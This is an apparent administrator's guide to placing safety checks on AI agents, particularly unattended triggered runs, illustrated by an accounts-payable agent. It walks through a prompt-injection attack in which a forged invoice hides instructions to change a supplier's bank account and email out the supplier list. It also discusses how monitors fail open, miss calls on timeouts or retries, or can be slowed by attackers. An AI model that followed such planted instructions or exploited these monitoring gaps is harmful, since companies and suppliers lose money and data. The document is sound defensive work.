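*Mind the GAP* compares a model's words with its actions in the same run, so it doesn't show whether a refusal in plain chat predicts what the model will do as an agent. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavior Beyond Text*, using 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave five open models (7 to 70 billion parameters) matching requests with and without tools. The models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. Of the requests each model had refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B)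 led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools.

A high refusal rate in chat did not reliably predict a small gap. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, nearly the highest rate of the five models, but had the largest gap. A safety reminder reduced the gap from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. The versions with tools also named the tools in the request, so Gupta and colleagues can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording.

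*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent. The researchers then added the parts of an agent's input one at a time and measured how well the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The score fell from 0.93 in chat to 0.74 with the full agent input. The biggest drop came from the tool specifications, the structured descriptions that tell a model which tools exist and how to call them. Rewriting the specifications as plain text raised the score to 0.89, while replacing their words with nonsense but keeping the structure raised it only to 0.78.

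If this explanation is right, harmless tools could also weaken refusals. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* by giving 11 models that can process images four ordinary tools, such as ones for zooming in and reading text from a picture. All 11 then answered a larger share of harmful requests, with an average increase of 5.7 percentage points. The increase was 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. A fake zoom tool that returned the original picture had almost the same effect as a real one, so what the tool returned mattered little. Failures became more common as the number of tool calls rose, which may be a problem for long unattended runs.

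Search alone had a similar effect on older and smaller models. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and four small open models. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 75% without search and 57% with one of two web search agents. Adding a safety prompt to that agent raised refusals to 73%. But on another set, with Wikipedia search, the safety prompt lowered refusals from 85% to 76%.

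In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) report more mixed results. They put four GPT models into five *harnesses*, the instructions and software that turn a model into an agent, and made 50 harmful chemistry requests. With a harness called DrugAgent, GPT-5.2 went from answering 2% of the plain requests to 72%. With another, STELLA, none of the four models became less safe on plain requests. GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four, did not become less safe on plain requests in any of the five harnesses.

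Attackers who kept rewording the request in response to GPT-6-Luna's answers did succeed more often when the model ran in the harnesses, at rates between 8% and 30%, compared with 2% for the model alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that a company should test the whole agent, and test it again whenever the model, instructions or tools change.

These experiments are a good reason not to exempt agents from a policy just because the model behaves well in chat. They also suggest that a company can't learn much about what a model will do with tools by trying out a policy in chat first, though the trial will show how often the policy interrupts people. None of the experiments compared a run that a person started with the same run on a schedule, so they don't show that scheduled agents are less safe than interactive ones. The case for stricter rules at 2:00 is based on the absence of a person and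 the source of the input.

### Official guidance on autonomy

The Singapore framework is the most detailed official guidance here. The government launched it on January 22, 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry. Version 1.5 followed in May, with an update in June. It describes four levels of human involvement:

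- The agent proposes, and a person approves every action.
- The agent and a person work together, with approval at significant steps.
- The agent works alone and asks for approval only at critical steps or failures.
- The agent works without approval, and people may audit it afterwards.

The accounts-payable agent's nightly run is at the last level. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale, so it recommends approval at selected points, such as before irreversible actions like making payments or sending messages. An agent that emails suppliers at 2 a.m. would therefore need approval while its approver is asleep.

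IMDA's risk factors include access to sensitive data, the ability to change things, whether a mistake can be undone, contact with outside systems and freedom to choose the steps. They don't include what starts a run. By this reasoning, a scheduled agent that summarizes unpaid invoices for the manager needs less control than an interactive agent that can change bank details. The kind of run is useful for setting scope because it usually shows whether a person is present, but it doesn't show what the agent can do.

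Two of IMDA's case studies show the difference. At a private bank owned by OCBC, predefined workflows start agents that draft reports on where customers' wealth came from. The agents do narrow tasks, and people review the results and make the decisions. Dayos, an automation company, sends all its internal IT tickets to the same agent but sets the agent's freedom by the type of ticket. The company sorts tickets by how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the simplest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't act on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

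In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reported in February that the initiative would cover security, identity and how agents work together. NIST then planned listening sessions with the finance, healthcare and education sectors and asked for applications by March 20, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It also released a concept paper on how software and AI agents should identify themselves and get permission to act. That work is relevant to whose credentials a run uses, but it doesn't yet give companies a scale for matching oversight to autonomy.

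### A scope for each type of policy

The table below applies these arguments to the accounts-payable department, whose general assistant can't change anything. A company with different tools would need to change the cells.

| Policy type | Chat | Interactive agents | Automatically triggered agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive language | Cover. Employees write freely and read the replies themselves. | Cover. The agent could also send abusive text to a supplier. | Cover only what the agent sends. An angry supplier's invoice still needs processing. |
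| Sensitive data in prompts | Cover. People paste in data that the assistant doesn't need. | Cover, with an exception for data the job needs. The agent can't match invoices without supplier details. | Check the saved instructions when someone changes them. A check on every payload would match almost every invoice, because invoices contain bank details. |
| Prompt injection | Cover. A clerk can ask about a forged invoice without knowing it. | Cover. The agent can act on a hidden instruction before the clerk reads the reply. | Cover, with the strictest settings. An attacker can start the run, and nobody is watching. |
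| Confidential retrieval | Rely on the employee's permissions. The reader may open the file anyway. | Filter, except for files the task needs. The agent can pass the contents on. | Filter, with fewer exceptions. The agent may use the manager's access and send the result to someone without it. |
| Outbound writes | Include chat in the base policy. It costs nothing now and will matter if the assistant gets an email tool. | Cover, and flag unusual recipients. The clerk may have a good reason to write to a new supplier. | Cover, block unknown recipients and limit the number of writes. One error can repeat forty times before morning. |

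## Placing the checks along a run

A policy whose scope includes "automatically triggered agents" may still have nothing to check in their runs. For example, a prompt-injection policy that examines only what people type won't examine a forged invoice that arrives by email. Administrators therefore need to know where in a run each check operates and whether unattended runs pass through that point.

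### Six points where a check can operate

| Point | Chat | Interactive agent | Automatically triggered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Every request | The message that starts the run, and any follow-ups | None, apart from instructions someone saved earlier |
| Trigger payload | None | None | At the start of every run |
| Retrieved content | Whenever the assistant searches or opens a file | Same | Same |
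| Tool call, before it runs | Mostly searches | Searches and write actions | Searches and write actions |
| Tool output | Mostly search results | Search results, records, confirmations | Same |
| Final response | A person reads each one | A person reads it, mostly at the end | Often nobody reads it |

Retrieved content and tool output overlap because a search tool returns documents as its output. They have separate rows because products check them for different things. One check might scan a document for hidden instructions, while another covers only its folder or label.

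Glean's *Sensitive content in user prompt* describes a check on the user's message. Administrators define text patterns for items such as passwords, card numbers and IBANs (international bank account numbers), and the software compares each message with these patterns before the message reaches the model. The check doesn't cover retrieved data or the model's replies, but administrators can apply it to automatically triggered agents. Glean doesn't explain what counts as the user's message when an email starts the run. An administrator can find out by setting the policy to flag matches and emailing the agent a made-up IBAN.

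The builder can filter events at the trigger, before a run starts. Microsoft recommends narrowing what activates a Copilot Studio trigger. For example, the accounts-payable agent might start only for emails from known suppliers. But an invoice from a new supplier would then sit in the mailbox until someone looked at it.

Glean applies its prompt-injection check to user input and to data the agent retrieves. Its checks for malicious code and harmful content cover user input and the response. If a run has no user input, those two checks may cover only the response.

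Google lets administrators stop Gemini, its AI assistant, from using sensitive sources. A rule can cover all Gemini interactions, including chats and steps in Workspace Studio flows, or only the Studio steps. A company could let employees ask about restricted files in chat while keeping the same files out of automated flows. These rules don't cover Gemini Enterprise or Gemini in Chrome.

Glean's *Untrusted URL monitoring* covers the final response. The policy looks for links that the model invented or copied from an untrusted source, because such a link can lead to a phishing page or carry stolen data in its address. Administrators can have the software flag these links or remove the riskier ones. Two details matter for unattended runs:

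- An agent sends email through a tool call, so a check on the final response probably doesn't cover links in that email.
- If an administrator trusts links from all tools, a link in a forged invoice becomes trusted as soon as the mailbox tool returns it. The administrator can exclude that tool.

### How Glean checks a tool call

Glean's agent access policies, which the previous sections used as examples of scope, work on individual tool calls. A run that searches three times and sends one email goes through the following steps four times:

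1. The agent requests a tool.
2. The software finds the policies whose scope includes this user, agent and kind of run. Each policy can hold up to 20 rules, and each rule names the tools it applies to.
3. Before the tool runs, "tool call" rules compare its name and inputs with their conditions. A match can block the call or flag it for review.
4. If no rule blocks the call, the tool runs.
5. "Tool output" rules then examine the data that the tool returned. A match can discard all of it, remove only the matching items or flag the call.
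6. The agent receives what is left and decides on its next step.

Glean gives this condition for monitoring email to outsiders:

`params.to not like '%@yourcompany.com'`

It matches when the recipient's address does not end in @yourcompany.com. `params` refers to the agent's proposed inputs to the tool, `to` is the input that holds the recipient, and `%` stands for any text. Input names differ between tools. Glean's *Find a tool's schema* tells administrators to find them by running an agent in preview mode and opening the tool call.

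The condition is easy to read but has gaps. It checks only the "to" field, so if the email tool has a separate field for blind copies, an agent could still copy a stranger. If the tool accepts several addresses as one piece of text, a list that ends with a colleague's address would also pass. The condition also flags every email to a genuine supplier, so the accounts-payable department would need to add approved addresses before using it to block anything.

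Whether a check should come before or after a tool call depends on the tool. Before a search runs, only the query is available to check, so a rule about confidential files has to be applied to the documents the search returns. For a write action such as sending an email, a check on the output comes too late, because discarding the tool's confirmation doesn't recall the email.

When several policies match a call, the most restrictive outcome applies. To exempt one supplier from a block, an administrator therefore has to write the exemption into the blocking rule's condition rather than into a second policy.

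Glean says the same rules work for its own tools and for those connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside systems. That makes the tool call a good place to apply a company's most important restrictions, because chat, interactive agents and scheduled agents all need tool calls to take action.

### The request that Copilot Studio sends to a security service

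In Copilot Studio, a company can connect an outside security service that approves or blocks each tool call. The company can build or buy this service. Before every call, the agent sends the service a description of what it plans to do and waits briefly for an answer.

Microsoft's instructions for developers list what the request contains:

| Part of the request | Contents | Required? |
|---|---|---|
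| User message | The message behind the current task | Yes |
| Background | The agent's reason for choosing the tool, recent chat messages and earlier tool outputs | No |
| Tool | Its name, type and description | Yes |
| Input values | For an email, the recipients | Yes |
| Agent | Which agent this is and where it runs | Yes |
| User | Who is interacting with the agent | No |
| Trigger | What started the agent | No |

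In Microsoft's sample request, a user has asked the agent to email a customer, and the agent has looked up the address. The planned email has the customer in the "to" field and a blind copy to "hacker@evil.com". The sample reply blocks the email and gives the blind copy as the reason. A rule that checked only the "to" field would have allowed the email.

The user and trigger fields are optional, presumably because some runs have no user and others no event trigger. Microsoft's guide for administrators, which is still prerelease documentation, says the agent shares the trigger "where applicable". A service could read the two fields and choose its rules accordingly:

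1. If the trigger field names an email or schedule trigger, block changes to supplier records and emails to unknown recipients.
2. If there is a user and no trigger, allow a new recipient but log the email for review.
3. If both fields are empty, apply the strict rules, because the service has no evidence that anyone is present.

The service shouldn't treat every request with a trigger as unattended, because Microsoft's sample includes both a user and a trigger even though a person typed the messages. A filled-in user field doesn't prove that someone is present either, since the new triggers that run with a colleague's credentials might put that colleague's name there. Developers should capture real requests from a chat-started run and an email-started run and compare them before writing rules.

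They should look at the user message field at the same time. It is required, but Microsoft's reference doesn't explain what it contains when nobody has typed anything. The request can also name a parent agent, which would let the service apply stricter rules to work that one agent has handed to another.

Microsoft's outside check has a coverage gap that affects interactive agents more than triggered ones. The check skips "classic" agents, which don't use generative orchestration, the feature that lets a model choose its own steps and tools. Event triggers require that feature, so any agent with an event trigger is eligible for the check, but a clerk could still be chatting with a classic agent that isn't.

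Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario much like the accounts-payable case. A finance agent processes every message sent to an invoice mailbox. An attacker's email looks like an invoice but tells the agent to search its knowledge base for unrelated sensitive information and send the results to the attacker. Before the search, Copilot Studio sends the security service the query, the results of earlier steps and context from the email. The service blocks the search, so the agent never obtains the information.

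The scenario shows why the extra context is useful. A rule about recipients would have stopped this attack only at the final email, and a rule about searches would have worked only if the query looked suspicious on its own. But Microsoft wrote the scenario to explain its own security product, Defender, and gives no figures for how often Defender catches such attacks or blocks genuine invoices.

A drawback of sending this context is that the service receives chat messages and tool outputs, which for this department include suppliers' bank details. Microsoft warns that an outside provider may process and store the data in another region.

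A company that uses Defender should check that its alerts work before relying on them at night. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* explains that if the Microsoft 365 connector is missing, Defender still blocks suspicious calls but its portal shows no alerts about them. A clerk would at least see a message about the block, but when an email starts the run, the security team might not find out.

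### What OpenAI and Google check

OpenAI's *action constraints* apply to the requests an agent sends to an app. The builder of a workspace agent describes a restriction in ordinary language, and the software turns it into a rule for the builder to review. For example, a rule might let the agent send email only to one company's domain or read only one document.

The constraint doesn't filter what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential". The agent can still search for "Hartley" and receive an email that contains "confidential". To keep such emails from the agent, the builder has to restrict the app's access or leave the app out. Glean's output rules can remove items after a search if the tool returns a label or another attribute that the rules can match.

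For the forged invoice, a limit on recipients would be more useful than a limit on search terms. The hidden instruction could still reach the model, but the agent couldn't email the supplier list to the attacker. Since the builder attaches the constraint to the agent, it should apply at 2:00 as well as at 10:00. But builders set these constraints one agent at a time, so an administrator can't assume every agent has them.

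Google's data loss prevention (DLP) for Workspace Studio checks every step of a flow before it runs. An administrator can base a rule on three things:

- *Referenced sources* are the files, emails or other data behind the variables that a step uses.
- *Step inputs* are the text and values that go into the step.
- *Audience* is who will be able to see the result.

Google illustrates the difference with a three-step flow. It starts when someone changes a spreadsheet labeled "need to know". Gemini then drafts an email from a harmless value in the changed row, and the flow sends the draft to a group that includes an outsider.

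| The rule blocks a step if... | Result |
|---|---|
| its inputs are sensitive | The email goes out, because neither the value nor the draft is sensitive |
| its sources or its inputs are sensitive | The flow stops before Gemini writes the draft, because the spreadsheet is sensitive |
| its inputs are sensitive or its audience is external | Gemini writes the draft, but the flow stops before sending it |

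None of these rules would suit accounts payable without changes. Invoices contain account numbers, so a rule against sensitive sources would stop nearly every run, even when a step uses only the sender's address. A rule against all external audiences would stop every confirmation to a supplier. Google also lets administrators combine conditions, so that a flow stops only when data from a source with a particular label would go to an outsider.

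Text that Gemini writes from a labeled file doesn't inherit the label, so a later step may treat a summary of a restricted contract as ordinary text. Studio's DLP also doesn't scan files that outsiders own or Drive files linked by URL. Both exceptions apply when a supplier shares an invoice as a link to its own Drive file.

Some companies can run these flows without DLP. Google's August 17 announcement, *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026), introduced flows that can send email on their own, where Studio had previously only drafted it. Google's Business editions include the new features but not DLP for Studio, which requires one of several Enterprise, Frontline or Education editions.

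### Why a control on the employee's device misses cloud runs

*Endpoint data loss prevention* is software that monitors what people do with sensitive data on company computers. Microsoft says a policy can warn or stop employees who paste credit card numbers into ChatGPT in a browser on Windows computers enrolled in Purview. It describes similar controls for uploading files to AI sites.

At 2:00, the vendor's servers start the agent, read the mailbox and change a supplier record. Nobody pastes or uploads anything, and the clerks' computers may be switched off, so a device policy would not check any part of that run, even if it covered every employee in the company.

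Checks on the user's device also miss much of an interactive run, even though a person is present. When a clerk messages the agent, the request leaves from the clerk's browser, but the agent's later tool calls go directly from the vendor's cloud to the supplier database, without passing through the clerk's computer.

A separate Purview control can prevent Copilot Studio agents from processing files with a chosen sensitivity label. Microsoft supports it only for agents built for Teams, SharePoint and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and only when the agent's knowledge source is SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage service. It therefore doesn't support the control for an invoice that arrives in a mailbox, because the mailbox isn't a SharePoint source.

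The device policy is still worth having. If a clerk pastes supplier records into an AI site that the company doesn't manage, the company's cloud policies don't apply, and the clerk's computer may be the only place to block the paste.

GitHub, where developers store and review code, has the same division between local and cloud runs. Its assistant, Copilot, can work in a developer's editor or command line, and a separate cloud agent works on GitHub's servers. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (June 2, 2026) describes cloud runs that start hourly, daily or weekly, or when someone reports an issue or proposes a code change.

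GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* explains that switching off the cloud agent doesn't switch off third-party agents such as Claude and Codex, which have their own settings. Agents in the code editor Visual Studio Code are separate again. Other controls apply in some places and not others:

- **Approved tools.** A company can keep a private list of approved MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside tools. GitHub applies this list to the command line and editors, but not to cloud agents.
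- **Skipping approval.** On July 27, GitHub (2026) extended a shared settings file to the Copilot app and the cloud agent. The file can control plugins in both, but its ban on skipping approval prompts applies only to the app, the command line and Visual Studio Code.
- **Excluded files.** Companies can tell Copilot to ignore certain files. In an editor, the local software asks GitHub's server which files to exclude. GitHub's help page says this doesn't work in editors' agent modes. GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) extended the feature to the app and command line on September 2, without mentioning the cloud agent.

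The difference in approval prompts is reasonable, because nobody is there to answer them during a cloud run. But a company that relies on those prompts to stop dangerous commands needs another limit in the cloud. For scheduled runs, GitHub lets the person who creates the automation choose its tools, so an automation that only labels issues needn't be able to propose code changes.

GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* says that cloud runs can use either isolated sandboxes or GitHub Actions, the company's automation service, and that policy coverage differs between them. Runs that start when a developer assigns an issue to Copilot currently have to use Actions, so testing a setting in a sandbox doesn't show whether it works for those runs. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* similarly advises administrators to check which clients support a setting before they configure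 it.

### One forged invoice, traced through every point

Suppose a forged Hartley invoice reaches the accounts-payable mailbox at 23:10. The PDF contains instructions in white text for the agent to replace Hartley's bank account number and email the full supplier list to an outside address.

The company still has the three policies from its inventory. Only one of them, the ban on emailing strangers, was written for automatically triggered runs. The company has also added a check for account numbers in typed messages, a link check on responses in all three kinds of run, and endpoint DLP on the clerks' computers.

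The last column of the table shows what would have happened if a clerk had asked the general assistant, "What does Hartley want us to pay?"

| Point | Email-started run at 23:10 | The same invoice in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's computer | Not involved | Runs but finds nothing, because the clerk pastes no data |
| User's message | No message to check | Runs but finds no account number |
| Trigger payload | Unchecked, because the prompt-injection policy excludes this run | No payload |
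| Retrieved content: the PDF | Unchecked for the same reason | **Fires** on the hidden text and stops the run |
| Tool call: change Hartley's account number | No rule applies, and the change goes through | Not reached, and the assistant can't change records |
| Tool call: look up all suppliers | No rule applies | Not reached |
| Tool output: the supplier list | The interns rule checks the manager's login and finds no match | Not reached |
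| Tool call: email the list | **Fires** and blocks the email | Not reached |
| Final response | Runs but finds no links, and nobody reads the response | Not reached |

One check fires in each case, but in the run started by email, it fires after the agent has changed the account number. Someone who investigates the blocked email the next morning might discover the change before the company pays Hartley. If the attacker had not asked for the supplier list, no check would have fired.

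Extending the prompt-injection policy to triggered runs could stop this attack when the agent reads the PDF. That check can miss a cleverly worded instruction, so the company should also block tool calls that change bank account numbers in those runs. A rule on the tool call can't tell a forged account number from a genuine new one, so it would have to block every change and leave the genuine ones for a clerk to make.

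That second rule also protects against a simpler forgery with no hidden text. If the invoice openly states that Hartley has changed banks, there may be no prompt injection to detect, and an agent whose job includes updating supplier records would be following its instructions by making the change. In chat, none of the company's checks would catch the forgery either, so the clerk would have to be suspicious enough to call Hartley on a number the company already had.

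## Choosing what happens on a match, an error or a timeout

If the accounts-payable department extends its prompt-injection policy to runs started by email, it must also decide what happens when the policy finds a match. The policy could stop the run, refuse one tool call, remove the suspicious data or flag the match for later review. It could also pause the run until a person approves it, but that is harder to arrange late at night. The department needs a separate setting for when the check returns an error or times out.

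| Response | A clerk is present | Nobody is present |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | The clerk sees an error and rewords the request or does the job by hand | The remaining work waits until someone notices, and earlier changes stay in place |
| Refuse one tool call | The agent reports what it couldn't do, and the clerk can help | The agent tries another way or finishes without that step |
| Filter the data | The clerk may notice that a document is missing | The agent works from incomplete data, and the result may look normal |
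| Flag for review | The action goes through, and the clerk may catch a mistake | The action goes through, and the reviewer is the first to see it |

Filtering can cause errors that are hard to trace when an agent runs at night, even though it seems like the mildest way to intervene. Suppose a filter removes a purchase order labeled "Confidential" from the agent's search results at 2:00 a.m. The agent can't find the order for the matching invoice, so it reports the invoice as unmatched, and the supplier waits for payment. The clerk who reads the report has no reason to suspect that a policy hid the order.

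A stopped run can be just as hard to spot. In *problem with triggers in copilot studio*, Jakubčík (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum why an agent repeatedly stopped responding to incoming emails while Power Automate reported no errors. A Microsoft moderator replied that a flow can show success because it often confirms only that Copilot Studio accepted the request. No policy was involved in that case, but an administrator who relied on the flow's status could miss a blocked run in the same way. In both cases it helps to compare counts, for example by checking that the morning report accounts for all forty invoices that arrived.

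Some products can't remove sensitive data and let the rest of a message or tool call through. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise* explains that Model Armor, Google's screening service, doesn't return a masked version of a message that contains sensitive data, so if blocking is on, Gemini Enterprise blocks the whole message. Copilot Studio's connection to outside security services also accepts only "allow" or "block" for a whole tool call. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* warns that if an administrator picks an action that would alter the data, CrowdStrike's software reports the match and allows the call. If a rule were meant to black out account numbers in an email, the agent would therefore send the email with the numbers visible.

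### Stopping the run or refusing one step

Glean uses "block" for two different responses. A block under its content policies, such as the one against prompt injection, can stop the whole run. With the setting "Block and fail only high-severity violations", Glean stops the run on a high-severity match and flags anything less severe. A block under its agent access rules stops only one tool call, and the agent continues.

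Suppose the nightly run processes 40 invoices and the seventh contains a hidden instruction. A content policy that rates the instruction as high severity stops the run there. The draft payments for the first six invoices remain, and the other 34 invoices wait. When someone restarts the run, the agent may draft the first six payments again unless the builder has guarded against duplicates. An access rule that instead blocks the email resulting from the instruction would let the agent go on to the eighth invoice.

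Stopping the run is still the better response to a suspected prompt injection. The agent has already read the attacker's instruction, so if the policy blocks only the email, the agent may try to follow the instruction in another way. Blocking one call suits mistakes in a single action, such as a wrong recipient. The department can also make stopping less disruptive by giving each invoice its own run, as the email trigger already does, so that a stop delays one supplier instead of 34.

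Glean describes its alignment check for write actions as pausing or flagging a run, but the setup instructions list only "Flag for review". An administrator should assume that a suspicious change made during an unattended run will go through.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what a block does. Microsoft tells administrators that the agent immediately stops and notifies the user, but tells developers that the agent skips the tool. A company should find out which happens in its own environment, because skipping the tool could leave one email unsent, while stopping the agent could leave 34 invoices unprocessed.

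### What agents do after a refusal

The most detailed figures on refusals come from coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent receives each refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer path and not work around the block. A mistaken refusal therefore usually leads to one retry.

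OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review because they went beyond the agent's *sandbox*, the restricted area where it may act freely. The reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. In a nightly run, with no user there to answer, those three jobs would still be unfinished in the morning.

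Refusing a single call without stopping the run also lets a hijacked agent try again. If a check catches 90% of forbidden calls and attempts are independent, an agent that tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Stopping the run after three refusals cuts that chance to 27%. A limit on refusals clearly helps, though these figures are rough because real attempts resemble one another and so aren't independent.

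Vendors set different limits on how many denials an agent can receive before it is stopped. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Claude Code originally ended an unattended run after three denials in a row or 20 in total. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a run with no way to ask a person no longer stops at those limits. Claude Code refuses the action, but the agent keeps working. This is convenient when the denials are false alarms, but worse than stopping when an attacker is behind them. A company that relied on the old behavior now needs its own limit.

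### Severity and confidence

*Severity* is how much harm a match would do if it were real, and *confidence* is how likely it is to be real. An impolite sentence can be a certain match with low severity. A weak sign that an invoice contains instructions to steal the supplier list has low confidence but high severity, and it deserves more attention at night than the impolite sentence.

Product labels can be misleading. ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* describes an "attack severity level" that administrators set. "Low" flags even slight hints of manipulation, while "High" flags only attempts detected with very high confidence. An administrator who assumes "High" is the strictest setting could therefore choose the most lenient one for the riskiest agent.

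Glean's content policies act on severity, and administrators can also adjust how confident the software must be before it reports a match. For traffic from outside applications, Glean offers one confidence threshold for flagging and another for blocking. For its own assistant and agents, the instructions describe one response per policy, whichever kinds of run the administrator selects, so the department can't assume that a single content policy can flag matches in chat and block them in triggered runs.

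### False alarms at 20,000 checks a day

Suppose the company expands to 2,000 triggered runs a day across all departments, with ten tool calls each. A policy that checks every call then runs 20,000 times a day. Assume that one call in 10,000 is a violation, that the check catches 90% of violations, and that it wrongly matches 0.5% of harmless calls.

- There are 2 violations a day. The check catches 1.8 on average and misses one about every five days.
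- There are about 100 false alarms a day, so fewer than 2% of matches are real.
- The chance that a run of ten calls has at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%. That is 98 runs a day.

The same false-alarm rate on 2,000 chat messages gives only 10 false alarms, because each message gets one check instead of ten.

Published figures suggest these assumptions are realistic. Trębacz and colleagues report that the Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted. Anthropic's check has a fast first stage that flags suspicious actions and a slower second stage that reconsiders only those. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls by employees and 52 real actions that went too far. The table applies Anthropic's rates to the company's 20,000 calls.

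| Check | Harmless calls blocked | Violations caught, out of 2 a day | False alarms a day | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.5% | 1.8 | 100 | 5% |
| Anthropic's two stages | 0.4% | 1.7 | 80 | 4% |
| Anthropic's first stage alone | 8.5% | 1.9 | 1,700 | 59% |

Using the first stage alone would catch about one more violation every five days, but it would also raise about 1,600 more false alarms a day. The rates come from coding, and 52 actions are a small sample, so results for an invoice agent could be better or worse.

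Whether 100 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the system does on a match. Stopping the run every time leaves the company with 98 unfinished jobs a day. If the system only refuses the tool call, most of those runs may still finish. Sending every match to a reviewer who needs three minutes for each takes five hours a day, and the reviewer will soon expect every match to be harmless.

In the invented example there are about 56 false alarms for every violation caught, so blocking is worthwhile if a violation does more than 56 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes up ten minutes of a clerk's time, blocking is easily worthwhile for a payment to a forged account but not for a rude sentence in a draft email.

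The company can also check fewer calls. If two of the ten calls in each run are write actions and the policy covers only those, there are 4,000 checks and 20 false alarms a day, which affect about 1% of runs. But the policy would then miss violations that involve only reading.

The 5% figure holds only if false alarms are spread at random, which is unlikely. If one supplier's invoice template sets off the check, the same supplier goes unpaid every time. The total number of affected runs may be lower, but that supplier will notice the problem long before it shows in the averages.

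### When the check doesn't answer

When a check breaks or responds too late, it *fails open* if it lets the action through and *fails closed* if it stops the action. Products handle these failures differently and have different defaults.

Glean's agent access rules fail open. If a rule contains a typo, refers to an unknown field or takes too long, Glean lets the call proceed so that important work doesn't break. Glean's instructions don't mention a way to change this. The checks normally add 10 to 50 milliseconds per call, so timeouts may be rare, but a mistyped rule fails open every time.

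Administrators can now choose whether a Copilot Studio agent goes ahead when an outside security service returns an error or doesn't answer in time. When Microsoft launched the preview in September 2025, an agent that got no answer within one second treated the action as approved. The steps for administrators now include a "Set error behavior" option, which allows the action by default and can be switched to block it. The developer instructions and a note further down the administrators' page still describe the old behavior, probably because they were written before the option existed. CrowdStrike, whose software has to work within the one-second limit, says Copilot Studio applies whichever behavior the administrator chose. An administrator who hasn't changed the setting should assume that the agent will go ahead after an error or timeout.

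Google leaves the choice to administrators too. If a company configures Model Armor through the API without specifying a mode, Gemini Enterprise fails closed, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*. During a failure, it blocks every request to the assistant and every response from it, including legitimate ones. Claude Code also fails closed. If Anthropic's server is supposed to review an action but returns no verdict, Anthropic says the agent may not carry out the action.

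If 0.2% of the checks in this example time out, failing open lets 40 calls a day through unchecked, while failing closed blocks them and disrupts about 2% of runs. At one violation per 10,000 calls, the unchecked calls would contain a violation about once every 250 days, whereas the check itself misses one every five days. On these numbers, failing open adds little risk and avoids a lot of disruption.

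However, the calculation depends on timeouts being random. If the security service is down, more than 800 calls go through unchecked in an average hour, and far more during the nightly batch. An attacker might also be able to slow the check, for example with an enormous invoice, so that malicious calls go through unchecked.

Failing closed is also less disruptive if the software tries again. If it makes a second attempt a minute later and delays are independent, only about one call every 12 days would time out twice. OpenAI's reviewer reports timeouts separately from denials and includes a message to the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe.

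### Choosing by reversibility

A workable rule is to fail open when someone can undo the action before it does harm, and to fail closed otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10 that the company used to grade harm in coding sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. For the accounts-payable agent, the rule might give these settings:

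| Tool call | If the check doesn't answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search purchase orders | Allow and log | Nothing changes, provided that the agent can't send the results out unchecked |
| Draft a payment | Allow and log | A clerk must release the payment |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Block, then retry | The next payment could go to a thief |
| Email an outsider | Block, then retry | Nobody can recall the email |

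Whether an agent's change to a supplier's bank details is reversible depends partly on whether anyone is watching the run. Anyone with access can restore the old account number in a minute, so if a clerk is watching, the change may well be reversible. If the agent makes the change unattended at 23:10 and the company pays suppliers at 6:00, the money goes to the new account before anyone corrects it.

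Products may not support a different setting for each tool. In Copilot Studio, administrators configure the outside check for an environment or a group of environments. The department could use an environment that fails open for an agent that only searches and drafts, and one that fails closed for the agent that sends email. Glean's access rules always fail open, so the department shouldn't rely on them alone to prevent an irreversible action. It could instead remove the tool for changing bank details from the triggered agent.

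### Flagging first, and why chat is a poor trial

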